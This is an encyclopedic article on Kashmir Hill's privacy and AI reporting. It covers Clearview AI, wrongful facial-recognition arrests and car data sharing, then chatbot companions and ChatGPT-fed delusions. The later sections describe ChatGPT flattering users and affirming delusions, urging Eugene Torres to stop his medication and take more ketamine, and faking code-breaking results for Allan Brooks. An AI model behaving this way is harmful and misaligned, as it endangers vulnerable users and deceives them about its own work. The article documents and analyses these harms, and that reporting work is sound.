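# Kashmir Hill's reporting on chatbot delusions, AI companions and privacy harms

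## Hill's privacy reporting before chatbots, from 2009 to 2024

Kashmir Hill is an American journalist who covers technology and privacy for The New York Times. She is best known for her 2020 exposé of Clearview AI, a company that identifies strangers from photographs of their faces, and for her 2025 reports on people who came to harm while using ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes replies to its users' messages. The ChatGPT reports drew wide attention to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. In the worst cases, sycophancy can feed a delusional spiral, a long conversation in which a user grows ever more convinced of a false belief that the chatbot keeps affirming. Hill's reports were among the first to document such harm from the users' own transcripts, and lawsuits and changes to ChatGPT followed.

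Hill started out at Above the Law, a blog of news and gossip about the legal profession. In April 2009 she reported there on a Fordham University professor whose students had compiled a dossier on Justice Antonin Scalia from information online. Scalia wrote back that the exercise was legal but showed terrible judgement. The same year she began a privacy blog, The Not-So Private Parts, which she later took to Forbes. She then worked at Fusion and Gizmodo before The Times hired her in 2019. The New Statesman's review of her book quotes her describing her beat as "the looming tech dystopia, and how we can try to avoid ...".

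### Early stories and two methods

Much of Hill's work starts with one person harmed by a data system and follows the records back to the cause. In 2016 she wrote about a Kansas farm whose residents had for years faced visits from police and from strangers accusing them of theft. MaxMind, a company that estimates where internet addresses are, had assigned about 600 million addresses to a point near the farm, its default when it knew only that an address was in the United States. MaxMind moved the point to a lake after Hill called. She later found a similar case in Pretoria. According to Longreads' summary, a man named John and his mother, Ann, were victims of faulty address mapping in which the US government played a large part.

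Hill also regularly tries technology on herself. For "The House That Spied on Me" (2018), she filled her apartment with internet-connected devices, and her Gizmodo colleague Surya Mattu built a router that logged what they sent out. At least one device transmitted data in every hour of the test. Early in 2019, she tried to live without Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, using software that blocked her access to the companies' servers. Amazon was nearly impossible to avoid because so many other companies run their websites on its servers. In 2024, she let AI make her decisions for a week.

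A self-test can show what a system does with one person's data, and a case history can show that someone was injured. Neither method shows how often the injury happens, so Hill usually has to leave that question open.

Hill's best-known Forbes post, from 2012, retold a story from Charles Duhigg's reporting in The New York Times Magazine about a teenager near Minneapolis who got baby coupons from Target before her father knew she was pregnant. Target did score shoppers on how likely they were to be pregnant, but the story about the teenager rests on one unnamed employee's account. The statistician Kaiser Fung also pointed out to the Financial Times in 2014 that nobody hears about the women who got the same coupons and were not pregnant.

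Two of Hill's Facebook stories have held up better. In 2014 she covered an experiment in which Facebook changed the emotional tone of the posts that 689,003 users saw, to find out whether their own posts would change too. It was a kind of A/B test, in which a company gives users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Hill found that Facebook had added "research" to its data policy four months after the experiment. Facebook replied that its earlier terms, on improving its services, already covered the work. At Fusion and Gizmodo she investigated "People You May Know", Facebook's friend-suggestion feature, after it recommended a psychiatrist's patients to one another. She traced many such suggestions to address books that other users had uploaded.

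### Clearview AI

In November 2019 Freddy Martinez, an analyst at the transparency group Open the Government, passed Hill a legal memo about Clearview, a company she had never heard of. The memo came from a 26-page file that the Atlanta police had released, as she recounted in Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*, a radio interview about her book. Paul Clement, a former US solicitor general, had written it to reassure police that they could use Clearview's product lawfully. The company claimed to have scraped, or copied in bulk, billions of photos from the internet and to be selling searches to hundreds of police agencies.

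Clearview was hard to find. Its website gave the address of a nonexistent building a few blocks from The Times. LinkedIn listed one employee, "John Good", who had two connections and was actually the co-founder Hoan Ton-That. Nobody returned Hill's calls, so she went to police officers who used the app. Several ran her photo to show her what it could do. Clearview had set an alert for her face, and it called the officers and told them to stop talking to her. For a while it also blocked searches for her face from returning any results. The episode gave Hill evidence that a private company could see whom the police were searching for and decide whether they found anyone.

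Clearview builds its database with software that downloads photos from public web pages and saves the address of each page. A neural network, a program trained on many faces, then converts each face into a faceprint, which is a list of numbers used to find other photos of the same person. Training adjusts the network so that two photos of one person produce nearly the same numbers, while photos of different people produce numbers that are further apart. Judge Hamilton's federal appeals court opinion in *In re Clearview AI* (2026) uses the term "facial vectors" for faceprints.

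In a police search, an officer uploads a picture, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software computes a faceprint, a list of numbers representing the face, and compares it with the stored ones. It then returns the photos with the closest faceprints, with links to the pages they came from. The officer follows the links to a name, and often to friends or a workplace. The software measures only resemblance, so if the culprit is not in the database, it will show the officer somebody else's face unless the cut-off for a match is strict.

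A bigger database is more likely to contain the right person, but also more likely to contain someone who looks very similar. Clearview advertised more than 50 billion photos by the time of a report in Fortune (2024). If its software confused two strangers only once in a billion comparisons, a search of 50 billion photos would still return about 50 pictures of the wrong people.

Experts whom Hill consulted in 2019 assumed that Clearview had made a technical leap. Her research for *Your Face Belongs to Us*, published in 2023, led her to reject that. Her first point in *A secretive startup's quest to end privacy through facial recognition*, her summary of the book, is that Clearview's tool "was not a technological breakthrough". Google had a similar tool by 2011, and Facebook engineers had rigged a phone to a baseball cap so that it called out the names of people the wearer looked at. Both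 companies chose not to release the technology. Clearview, working from freely shared algorithms and poorly protected photos, was willing to release it. Hill calls this "ethical arbitrage", and if she is right, others can do the same.

She has also reported on the tool's uses. A Homeland Security officer told her that a search had found a suspected child abuser in the background of a stranger's Instagram photo, behind the counter of a workout supplements company. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Clearview gave Ukraine its product for free. Ukrainians said they had used it to unmask Russian spies, and also to identify dead soldiers and send the pictures to their families, hoping to turn Russians against the war. Clearview also took credit for identifying a man who had allegedly planted fake bombs made from rice cookers, but New York police told BuzzFeed News that they had not used its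 technology in the case.

Hill also reported on face recognition outside policing. PimEyes offers a face search to anyone, with a smaller database than Clearview's. Madison Square Garden, the New York venue company, used face recognition to turn away lawyers from about 90 firms that were suing it. Hill bought tickets and went in with one of these lawyers, and a guard stopped the lawyer within a minute. The company called its policy "straightforward", according to an Apple News interview with Hill. Facebook, by contrast, shut down the system that recognised people in users' photos in November 2021 and promised to delete more than a billion faceprints.

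### Penalties imposed and penalties paid

European regulators have fined Clearview roughly €100 million, and there is no sign that it has paid any of it. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation with the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia, found in April that the company had paid nothing. CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reported the same later that year.

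| Where | Penalty or settlement | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| France, 2022 | €20 million, plus a later penalty for non-compliance | Unpaid |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | Unpaid |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | More than £7.5 million | Under appeal |
| Illinois, 2022 | Permanent limits on private customers | In force |
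| US class action, 2025 | Payment worth 23% of the company | Void since July 2026 |

The fines are hard to collect because Clearview appears to have no offices or assets in the European Union, and no treaty lets EU countries enforce such fines in the United States. When the Greek consulate in New York tried to serve notice of the fine, nobody came to receive it. A Greek official told Solomon that the strategy was to "name and shame". Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, says that EU data protection law does not apply to the company because it has no customers or place of business in the EU. He called the Dutch fine "unlawful" and "unenforceable", as Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reported.

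In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI that could lead to jail time for its executives, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

Clearview has chosen to fight in Britain, where a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction over it. A higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard the case over three days in October 2026, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, and its judgment is pending. The case depends largely on whether Clearview, or only its police customers, can be said to monitor people's behaviour. Clearview denies that it does, and says an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI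 spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

American law has had more effect, mainly through the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets individuals sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under the Act, and in the 2022 settlement the company accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access except in compliance with the Act. Since then, if not earlier, its customers have been government agencies and their contractors. In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a contract with Clearview worth up to $9.2 million.

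The people in Clearview's database have so far received nothing from the class action that followed Hill's exposé. Clearview could not afford large damages, so lawyers negotiated a payment equal to 23% of the company's value if it were sold or went public. The lower court valued that at about $51.75 million. All eight original class representatives refused the deal, and the lawyers replaced them. Twenty-three state attorneys general also opposed it, according to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*. Public Citizen, which acted for the objectors, argued that the deal made victims endorse the activity they were suing over.

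On 13 July 2026 the appeals court threw out the settlement because nobody had negotiated for the people who would get the fewest shares. Illinois residents were to get ten shares each, residents of three other states five, and everyone else one. Hamilton found no inherent problem with paying victims in equity. A separate California case is set for a jury trial on 1 March 2027, Biometric Update reported.

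### From a face match to an arrest

In January 2020, a few days before the Clearview story appeared, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters. They held him for about 30 hours on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. A police facial recognition system, not Clearview, had wrongly matched his driver's licence photo to the shop's video, as White (2024) recounts in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. Hill told his story that June, when it was the first publicly known case of its kind in the United States.

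A match like this was supposed to be only a lead. The police put Williams's photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him. She had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. A detective then applied for a warrant and, according to the lawsuit described in the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how weak the case was.

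The line-up was not independent of the software's match. When software that searches millions of faces for the closest resemblance makes a mistake, it picks someone who looks like the culprit, and a witness is then likely to make the same mistake. The ACLU of Maryland has made this argument in urging police there not to accept a line-up as independent confirmation.

Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in June 2024 and agreed to stop holding line-ups based on a face match alone. That practice led to every wrongful arrest from the technology in the city, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. The police must also train officers and audit every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to get a warrant, and a federal court can enforce the terms for four years, according to an ACLU summary (2024). Williams told Michigan Public that he was mostly happy, though he had wanted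 the police to give up the technology (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). Detroit's police chief said the new policy would be a national model. Metro Times pointed out that the department had arrested two other people after faulty matches despite earlier reforms.

Hill went on to report the arrests of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, Randal Reid in Georgia, and Porcha Woodruff in Detroit, who was eight months pregnant. Police jailed Reid for about a week over designer purses stolen in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. His case involved Clearview's software. By 2023, every person known to have suffered such an arrest was Black. Hill attributes this to developers having long trained their systems mostly on white men's faces. She adds that the systems have since improved a good deal, leaving police conduct as a large part of the problem.

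By June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* had counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in recent years. That is a small number compared with the roughly two million searches police ran on Clearview alone in 2023. It is also a minimum, because defendants may never learn that a face search led to their arrest.

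A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail after a false face recognition match sued in September 2026, alleging that North Dakota police had treated the match as probable cause (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*, 2026). In November, a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar suit proceed from a man whom police had jailed over a bad cheque. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and refused at this stage to shield the detective from liability (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

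### Medical photos and driving records

In August 2022 Hill described a different kind of false accusation. Google checks users' files against digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Since 2018 it has also used a classifier, software that estimates whether a new image shows abuse. Judging new images is much harder because the same picture can be a crime or a medical record, depending on why someone took it.

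A San Francisco father, whom Hill called Mark, had photographed his toddler's infection because a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied them to Google's servers. The classifier flagged them, a human reviewer at Google agreed, and the company closed his account and filed a report that reached the police. He lost his email, contacts, years of photos and, since Google was also his phone company, his number. The police searched the whole account and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator could not reach him because his phone and email no longer worked.

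Google still refused to restore the account. It told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos and had since flagged another video in the account. Mark did not remember the video but took it to be an innocent family moment. Hill found a second father, in Houston, with much the same story. Google closed more than 270,000 accounts over suspected abuse material in 2021, but it is not known how many of those closures were mistakes.

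Hill's driving stories of March and April 2024 began with Kenn Dahl, who drove a leased Chevrolet near Seattle. After his insurance premium rose by 21% in 2022, he asked the data broker LexisNexis for his file. The 258-page file listed 640 trips over six months, with times, distances, speeding, hard braking and sharp acceleration. The car had sent the data to General Motors through a feature called Smart Driver, and GM had passed it to LexisNexis, which used it to score drivers for insurers. Premiums were rising across the country at the time, so it is unclear from the file how much of the increase came from his driving, but an insurance agent told him the report was a factor.

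GM said customers had agreed to take part. Hill then found that the company had enrolled her own car. The sign-up had happened at the dealership, and she did not remember consenting.

The response came faster than the Clearview fines had. GM stopped sharing the data with brokers within two weeks of the first story. Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate carmakers, and disclosed that Hyundai had received about 61 cents a car for such data and Honda 26 cents. Texas sued GM in August 2024. In January 2025 the commission announced a settlement with GM, which became final a year later. It bars the company for five years from giving drivers' location and behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies.

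## AI companions and the first reports of delusions, from late 2024 to June 2025

Hill's reporting on chatbots began with another test on herself. In the autumn of 2024, she let generative AI, software that produces text, images or speech on request, run her household for a week. She used two dozen tools to make nearly 100 decisions, including what her family ate, what she wore and what colour to paint her office.

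Much of it went well. ChatGPT wrote a week's grocery list in seconds, though the list required her to cook three elaborate meals a day and included only one bar of dark chocolate as junk food. It recommended a bob that earned her compliments and picked a paint she liked from a photo of samples, although it got the name wrong. The software did worst when it had to stand in for her. Hill sent her mother a loving message through a video avatar of herself, and her mother thought she was angry. Her husband knew at once that she had not written the affectionate text he received telling him he could go golfing.

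Hill concluded that AI had made decent decisions faster than she would have, without terrible mistakes, but that it had pushed her towards the ordinary. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who shapes the character of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, told her that such models tend to give "the average of what everyone wants". Hill described a similar effect in a spring 2025 Fresh Air interview, *What happens when artificial intelligence quietly reshapes our lives?*, citing an experiment in which writers who had ChatGPT's help got better ratings individually for their short stories, but the stories converged on the same ideas.

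She also first encountered sycophancy that week. She told Fresh Air that ChatGPT was like a "personal hype man" that always tried to say yes. She attributed this to a stage of training in which people choose the best of several answers to the same question. The model learns to produce answers like the chosen ones, and people tend to choose answers that flatter them. Claude was the exception among the chatbots she tried. It called the experiment a bad idea and refused to make her decisions. She used ChatGPT most, partly because it would decide anything she asked.

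Berkman Klein Center's *I Took a ‘Decision Holiday’ and Put A.I. in Charge of My Life* (2024) quotes Judith Donath, who studies technology and society at Harvard, on her concern that an AI companion that never says the wrong thing "starts to replace the need to have friends".

### Ayrin and Leo

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker built it for that. *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (Hill, 2025) profiles a 28-year-old nursing student who goes by Ayrin online. To save money, she was living abroad while her husband, Joe, stayed in the United States. In the summer of 2024 she opened ChatGPT's personalisation settings, typed "Respond to me as my boyfriend" and told it to be dominant, possessive and protective. The chatbot took the name Leo.

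Leo quizzed Ayrin for exams, encouraged her at the gym and wrote erotica with her. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had trained its models not to write erotica, but she found that she could lead the conversation there gradually and ignore the orange warnings. She was soon spending more than 20 hours a week in the app, and in one week her phone recorded 56 hours.

Ayrin's main frustration was the context window, the amount of text a model can consider when writing a reply. Hers held about 30,000 words, which she used up in about a week. She then had to start a new version of Leo, which kept the outline of their relationship but lost the details. An imaginary blonde in their stories became a brunette, and Leo's replies were chaste until Ayrin coaxed it back into sexual conversation. She grieved each time, and by January 2025 she was on version 20.

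She first paid $20 a month, then moved to a $200 plan in December, hoping to keep one version of Leo permanently. The larger context window gave her only a couple of extra weeks. She did not tell Joe the price. When she typed that her bank account hated her, Leo replied that the plan was "worth the hit to your wallet" if it brought them closer. This could happen even if OpenAI never trained ChatGPT to sell upgrades, because a model that responds approvingly to most things its user does will respond the same way to her spending.

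Hill expected experts to condemn the relationship, but they did not. Marianne Brandon, a sex therapist, considered it real. She argued that every relationship comes down to neurotransmitters released in the brain, so it does not matter that a chatbot gives nothing back. Julie Carpenter, who studies attachment to technology, said users should remember that a chatbot is not a friend and does not have their interests at heart. Both could be right, since Brandon was talking about what users feel and Carpenter about whom they can trust. But Brandon advised against such relationships for adolescents.

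Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, had found ChatGPT's replies more compassionate than those of crisis line workers and thought an AI companion could do some good. But he feared that people who got used to endless empathy would value their real friendships less, and that the companies behind these companions would gain great power to manipulate users.

Ayrin knew that Leo was an algorithm. Her story is evidence that someone with friends, a husband and no delusions can become deeply attached to a chatbot. Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2025), a reprint of Hill's follow-up, reports that Leo became more sycophantic in January 2025. Ayrin had valued Leo because it sometimes told her she was wrong, and she asked how she was supposed to trust its advice now if it said yes to everything.

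Ayrin drifted away from Leo and was barely using ChatGPT by the end of March, but Hill told Fresh Air that spring that the relationship had been going strong when she and Ayrin last talked. Ayrin had founded an online community for people with AI partners, and she fell in love with a man she met there. She asked Joe for a divorce. On the podcast The Jordan Harbinger Show, Hill said she could not tell whether Leo had damaged the marriage or the problems came first. Ayrin found her new relationship "a little more tricky" than the one with Leo, because a human partner might judge her.

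### Chatbots that say "I", and teenagers who play with them

In *Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use ‘I’?*, Hill (2025) asked why companies make chatbots so humanlike. When her eight-year-old daughter asked ChatGPT for its favourite food, it answered pizza, which was "perfect for sharing with friends". Ben Shneiderman, an emeritus computer scientist at the University of Maryland, called such answers entertaining but "a deceit". He wants chatbots to be plain tools. He would have ChatGPT state that OpenAI designed it not to respond to certain requests, rather than apologise that it cannot help, to make clear who is responsible.

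Askell answered that tools have no judgement. A spanner can't object that something should not be built, and she wants Claude to be humanlike enough to explain a refusal. Hill's decision week gives Askell's view some support, because the makers of the chatbot that refused had deliberately given it a character. Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, objected less to the word "I" than to the performance of empathy, which draws some people into deep emotional involvement with a machine.

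Companies have a reason to keep the performance going. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan said that "dependence is problematic," but "it's good for business." Hindi (2025) repeated the remark for the university in *Robert*. Shneiderman was more hopeful, pointing to the human personas that some banks gave their cash machines in the 1970s. These soon disappeared because customers did not need them.

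Teenagers gave Hill a less alarming picture than she had expected. The Star's *What teens are doing with those role-playing chatbots* (2026), a reprint of her April story, began with a Chicago teacher who told her that students were dating chatbots. Hill joined online forums for users of such apps, introduced herself as a reporter and "an old", and spent a year talking to a boy named Quentin and his friends. Most of the teenagers laughed when she asked about dating bots, and Quentin told her, "It's literally ones and zeros." He had started using the chatbots at 13 and enjoyed running the characters over with a lawn mower.

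He thought the bots had improved his writing. Their constant questions may also have made it easier for him to talk about his feelings, which he believed made him a better boyfriend. After a break-up, his friend Sophia turned to her favourite characters, which comforted her by saying her ex would come back, though they had no way to predict this.

Other effects were bad. Quentin's friend Langdon once talked to bots for 14 hours straight and stopped only because his tablet broke. Teenagers who wanted company or advice complained that characters turned flirtatious. Character.AI, the service the group used most, barred under-18s in late 2025 after lawsuits from parents, but Quentin and his friends could still get in. The company said its software estimates age from a user's activity and is less likely to catch people who rarely log on. Quentin regretted the hundreds of hours he had spent on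 the app, but he would not delete it. He and his friends were only a few of the millions of users. Mathilde Cerioli, a scientist at the nonprofit Everyone.AI, warned that lonelier teenagers are more drawn to chatbots and more likely to be harmed by them.

### Eugene Torres

The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025), which Hill published on 13 June, describes people who, unlike Ayrin and Quentin, did not see their chatbot conversations as play. One of them, Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he asked it about the simulation theory, the idea that the world is a digital copy run by a powerful computer.

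ChatGPT replied that many people sense something scripted about reality, and asked Torres whether he had ever felt reality glitch. Torres, who had just been through a difficult break-up, said he hadn't really, but felt that something was wrong with the world. ChatGPT's replies grew longer and more ecstatic. It told him that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within, and that the world had been built to contain him.

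Torres came to believe that he could escape by unplugging his mind. He told ChatGPT about his routines and the drugs he took, and asked how to do it. It told him to give up his sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug, take more of the dissociative anaesthetic ketamine, and have "minimal interaction" with people. He followed the advice and cut off friends and family. He also asked whether he could fly from the top of his 19-storey building if he believed with his whole soul that he could. ChatGPT answered that he would not fall if he truly believed it.

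By then he was chatting for up to 16 hours a day, while still going to work. About five days in, he wrote that a message telling him to get mental help had appeared and then vanished. If it did appear, one of OpenAI's safeguards may have worked briefly. ChatGPT explained the message away as "the Pattern's hand", which made the warning part of the delusion.

He finally began to have doubts when he could not pay a $20 subscription fee. ChatGPT's schemes for raising the money failed, and he told it to stop flattering him and tell the truth. It answered, "I lied. I manipulated." It said it had tried to break him and had done the same to 12 other people, but was now undergoing a "moral reformation". It also said he should expose the deception by alerting OpenAI and journalists, including Hill.

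The confession was no more reliable than the chatbot's earlier claims. A language model continues a conversation with plausible text, and Torres had asked for a dark truth. Nothing in Hill's story indicates that the 12 other victims existed. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, told her that the chatbot was "still being sycophantic", because it had given Torres another heroic role. When the story came out, Torres believed he was in touch with a sentient AI and had to protect its morality from OpenAI.

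### Allyson, Alexander Taylor and a test of 38 models

Allyson, a 29-year-old mother of two who felt lonely in her marriage, asked ChatGPT in March whether it could reach spirits as a Ouija board is supposed to. It replied that "the guardians" were responding. She came to regard one of them, Kael, as her true partner. Her husband said she attacked him in late April during an argument about her use of ChatGPT, and the police charged her with domestic assault. The couple were divorcing when Hill wrote.

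Alexander Taylor, 35, had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. He had used ChatGPT for years without trouble. In March he began writing a novel with it, the conversations turned to AI sentience, and he fell in love with a character called Juliet. He became convinced that OpenAI had killed her and talked about revenge. In April his father called the police after Taylor punched him, and officers shot Taylor dead when he charged at them with a knife. Minutes earlier he had asked ChatGPT to let him talk to Juliet, and it had offered crisis resources.

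Hill also reported on a test by Vie McCoy, chief technology officer of the research firm Morpheus Systems. McCoy gave 38 AI models prompts that suggested psychosis, such as a user's claim to be a divine entity or to be talking with spirits. GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, affirmed the claims 68% of the time. The 2025 result for GPT-4o indicates that ChatGPT's replies to Torres and Allyson were not a rare glitch. Hill did not report the other 37 models' scores, however, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-4o was unusual. The test also did not measure how such replies affect users' minds.

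According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which Hill's article prompted, OpenAI released an especially flattering update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it within days. That update cannot explain the three cases on its own, because Allyson's and Taylor's troubles started before it and Torres's started after the withdrawal had begun.

### How ChatGPT chose Hill's sources

Hill found the story by replying to strangers who began emailing her in March 2025. They said that they had made a great discovery with ChatGPT and that it had told them to contact her. She described the usual sequence in The Verge's podcast interview *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025). ChatGPT persuaded a user that the discovery was real, and when the user asked what to do next, it advised telling the world and supplied a list of reporters.

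According to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch with*, ChatGPT recommended Hill as "empathetic" and "grounded", and as someone who had personally researched AI. Her published work would make her a plausible suggestion when a user wants a sympathetic technology reporter. Other journalists got similar messages, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone.

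The people who reached Hill this way had delusions about a secret they believed the public had to hear, and they were well enough to write an email about it. This was a poor way to find people who broke down in private. In the June story, Yudkowsky suggested that others might be "driven more quietly insane". It also could not show how many people had similar conversations and dismissed them. Hill found some cases another way. A friend of Allyson's husband described the couple's situation on Reddit, and Taylor's father was among the many who responded.

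Hill told The Verge that even hundreds of emails would not show whether the problem was common, because ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time. She doubted the companies' talk of rare "edge cases" but thought their own data held part of the answer, for instance in records of users who chatted eight hours a day for weeks and then disappeared.

### Did ChatGPT cause the delusions?

On the day the June story appeared, the technology blogger Gruber (2025) attacked the claim in its opening sentence that ChatGPT distorted Torres's sense of reality and almost killed him. He wrote that Hill had plenty of evidence that the chatbot fed Torres's delusions but "zero evidence" that it caused them. He pointed out that Torres had brought up the simulation himself, and argued that a man with prescriptions for sleeping pills, anti-anxiety drugs and ketamine did not sound stable to begin with. He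 compared the article to *Reefer Madness*, a 1930s film notorious for exaggerating the dangers of cannabis.

He is right that the sentence claims more than Hill could prove, even with "he said" attached. Torres and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might cause breaks with reality, but the story cites no doctor who had treated him. Torres was also already taking ketamine, which can make the world seem unreal by itself.

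Gruber also overstates his case. Hill reported the drugs Torres took, his break-up and his emotional fragility, so she did not present him as "completely mentally healthy". Nor did she say that the ketamine was prescribed. Many people take sleeping pills or anti-anxiety drugs without becoming psychotic. Asking about a theory made famous by *The Matrix* is not a delusion, and when ChatGPT asked Torres about glitches in reality, he said he had not really noticed any.

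The transcript, more than 2,000 pages long, records who introduced each idea, and by Hill's account the claim that Torres was a chosen soul came from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's advice to take more ketamine and suddenly stop his medication could have worsened his condition even if he had believed none of its claims, since those changes might disturb anyone's mind. The evidence supports saying that ChatGPT contributed to the crisis and made it more dangerous. But the transcript cannot show what state he was in before he started typing, or whether he would have broken down that month anyway.

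Taylor's case is harder to interpret. Taylor had used chatbots for years without trouble, then broke down within weeks of starting a new kind of conversation, which suggests that the conversation contributed. But schizophrenia and bipolar disorder can also flare up without such a trigger.

OpenAI's statement to Hill was closer to Gruber's position than to her opening line. The company said it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might "reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior". Jordan Harbinger, who interviewed Hill later in 2025, also doubted that ChatGPT had driven people mad. Hill told The Jordan Harbinger Show that people usually had "something else going on" in their lives, often loneliness, when they turned to the chatbot. She told The Verge that she had at first assumed her correspondents were mentally unstable and was surprised when many seemed not to be. She based that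 impression on interviews, without a clinical assessment. Readers kept telling her that this could never happen to them, and she looked for a case that would show, message by message, how the delusions developed.

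## The Allan Brooks transcript and the evidence on how delusions build

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, spent three weeks in May 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. He had no history of mental illness. He described his experience on Reddit, and he gave Hill and her Times colleague Dylan Freedman his entire ChatGPT history. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the analysis they published that August.

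Brooks talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, which filled over 3,000 pages. Hill and Freedman read hundreds of those pages. They used AI systems to search the chats by theme and summarise each day, so for much of the transcript they relied on software to identify what mattered. They also wrote code to check their statistics, showed parts of the transcript to a psychiatrist, AI researchers and OpenAI, and asked a mathematician about the formulas. They disclosed that The Times was suing OpenAI over copyright.

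### From pi to code-breaking

On 6 May Brooks's eight-year-old son showed him a video about memorising 300 digits of pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi. The conversation moved on to physics, and Brooks remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw this as the point where ChatGPT shifted from straightforward answers to flattery.

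By midnight, eight hours after the first question, ChatGPT was calling Brooks's vague idea about time and mathematics "revolutionary". Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

Five days in, Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence. It called their theory Chronoarithmics and told him it had commercial uses. When he wanted proof, it ran what it described as simulations and reported that they had broken the encryption that protects global payments. Brooks then warned security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, in messages that ChatGPT drafted. Only a mathematician at a US federal agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings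 were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him.

ChatGPT also proposed a levitation machine and a force-field vest. Several of Brooks's friends came to believe in the discoveries too, which makes it harder to attribute the whole episode to his state of mind.

Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. Near the end he asked whether the whole thing could be a hallucination, and ChatGPT answered, "The work is sound." He then described the project to Google's chatbot Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks confronted ChatGPT, and after a long exchange it said the discoveries were not real.

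### Five things that kept the delusion going

Toner, like Hill on Fresh Air, attributed the flattery to training on people's ratings. Brooks's conversation began about a week after OpenAI withdrew its most flattering update to GPT-4o. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the March version the company restored was also too sycophantic.

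ChatGPT kept overruling Brooks's doubts for reasons beyond flattery. Toner compared chatbots to improvising actors, because they choose each reply to fit the scene so far. Advice to get some sleep and call a friend would not fit well in a story about earth-shattering mathematics. Jared Moore, the Stanford computer scientist Hill had consulted about Eugene Torres, speculated that ChatGPT had picked up its urgency and cliffhangers from thrillers and film scripts in its training data. He also suggested that OpenAI might have optimised it to hold users' attention. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at OpenAI, said the company wanted people to return regularly but not to stay for hours.

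The length of the conversation made the problem worse. ChatGPT wrote more than 11 words for every one of Brooks's, so it was continuing a text made up mostly of its own earlier claims. An exaggeration from the first evening could become a premise for the rest of the conversation.

Starting a new ChatGPT conversation used to clear the context window. That protection weakened in February 2025, when OpenAI released cross-chat memory, which carries information from earlier conversations into new ones and was on by default. Hill and Freedman noted that reports of delusional chats seemed to increase at about the same time. But OpenAI was also making ChatGPT more flattering that spring, so it is unclear from the timing which change was responsible.

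Finally, ChatGPT faked results. It first wrote real programs to attack encryption, but when they made little progress, it reported that they had worked. It also claimed to be working while Brooks slept, which it could not do. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that the theory blurred technical terms with their everyday meanings. He said that when language models are asked to write code to verify something, they will often "cheat like crazy". Brooks could not tell that the results were faked, so when he asked for proof, he only got more false evidence.

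### Would another chatbot have done the same?

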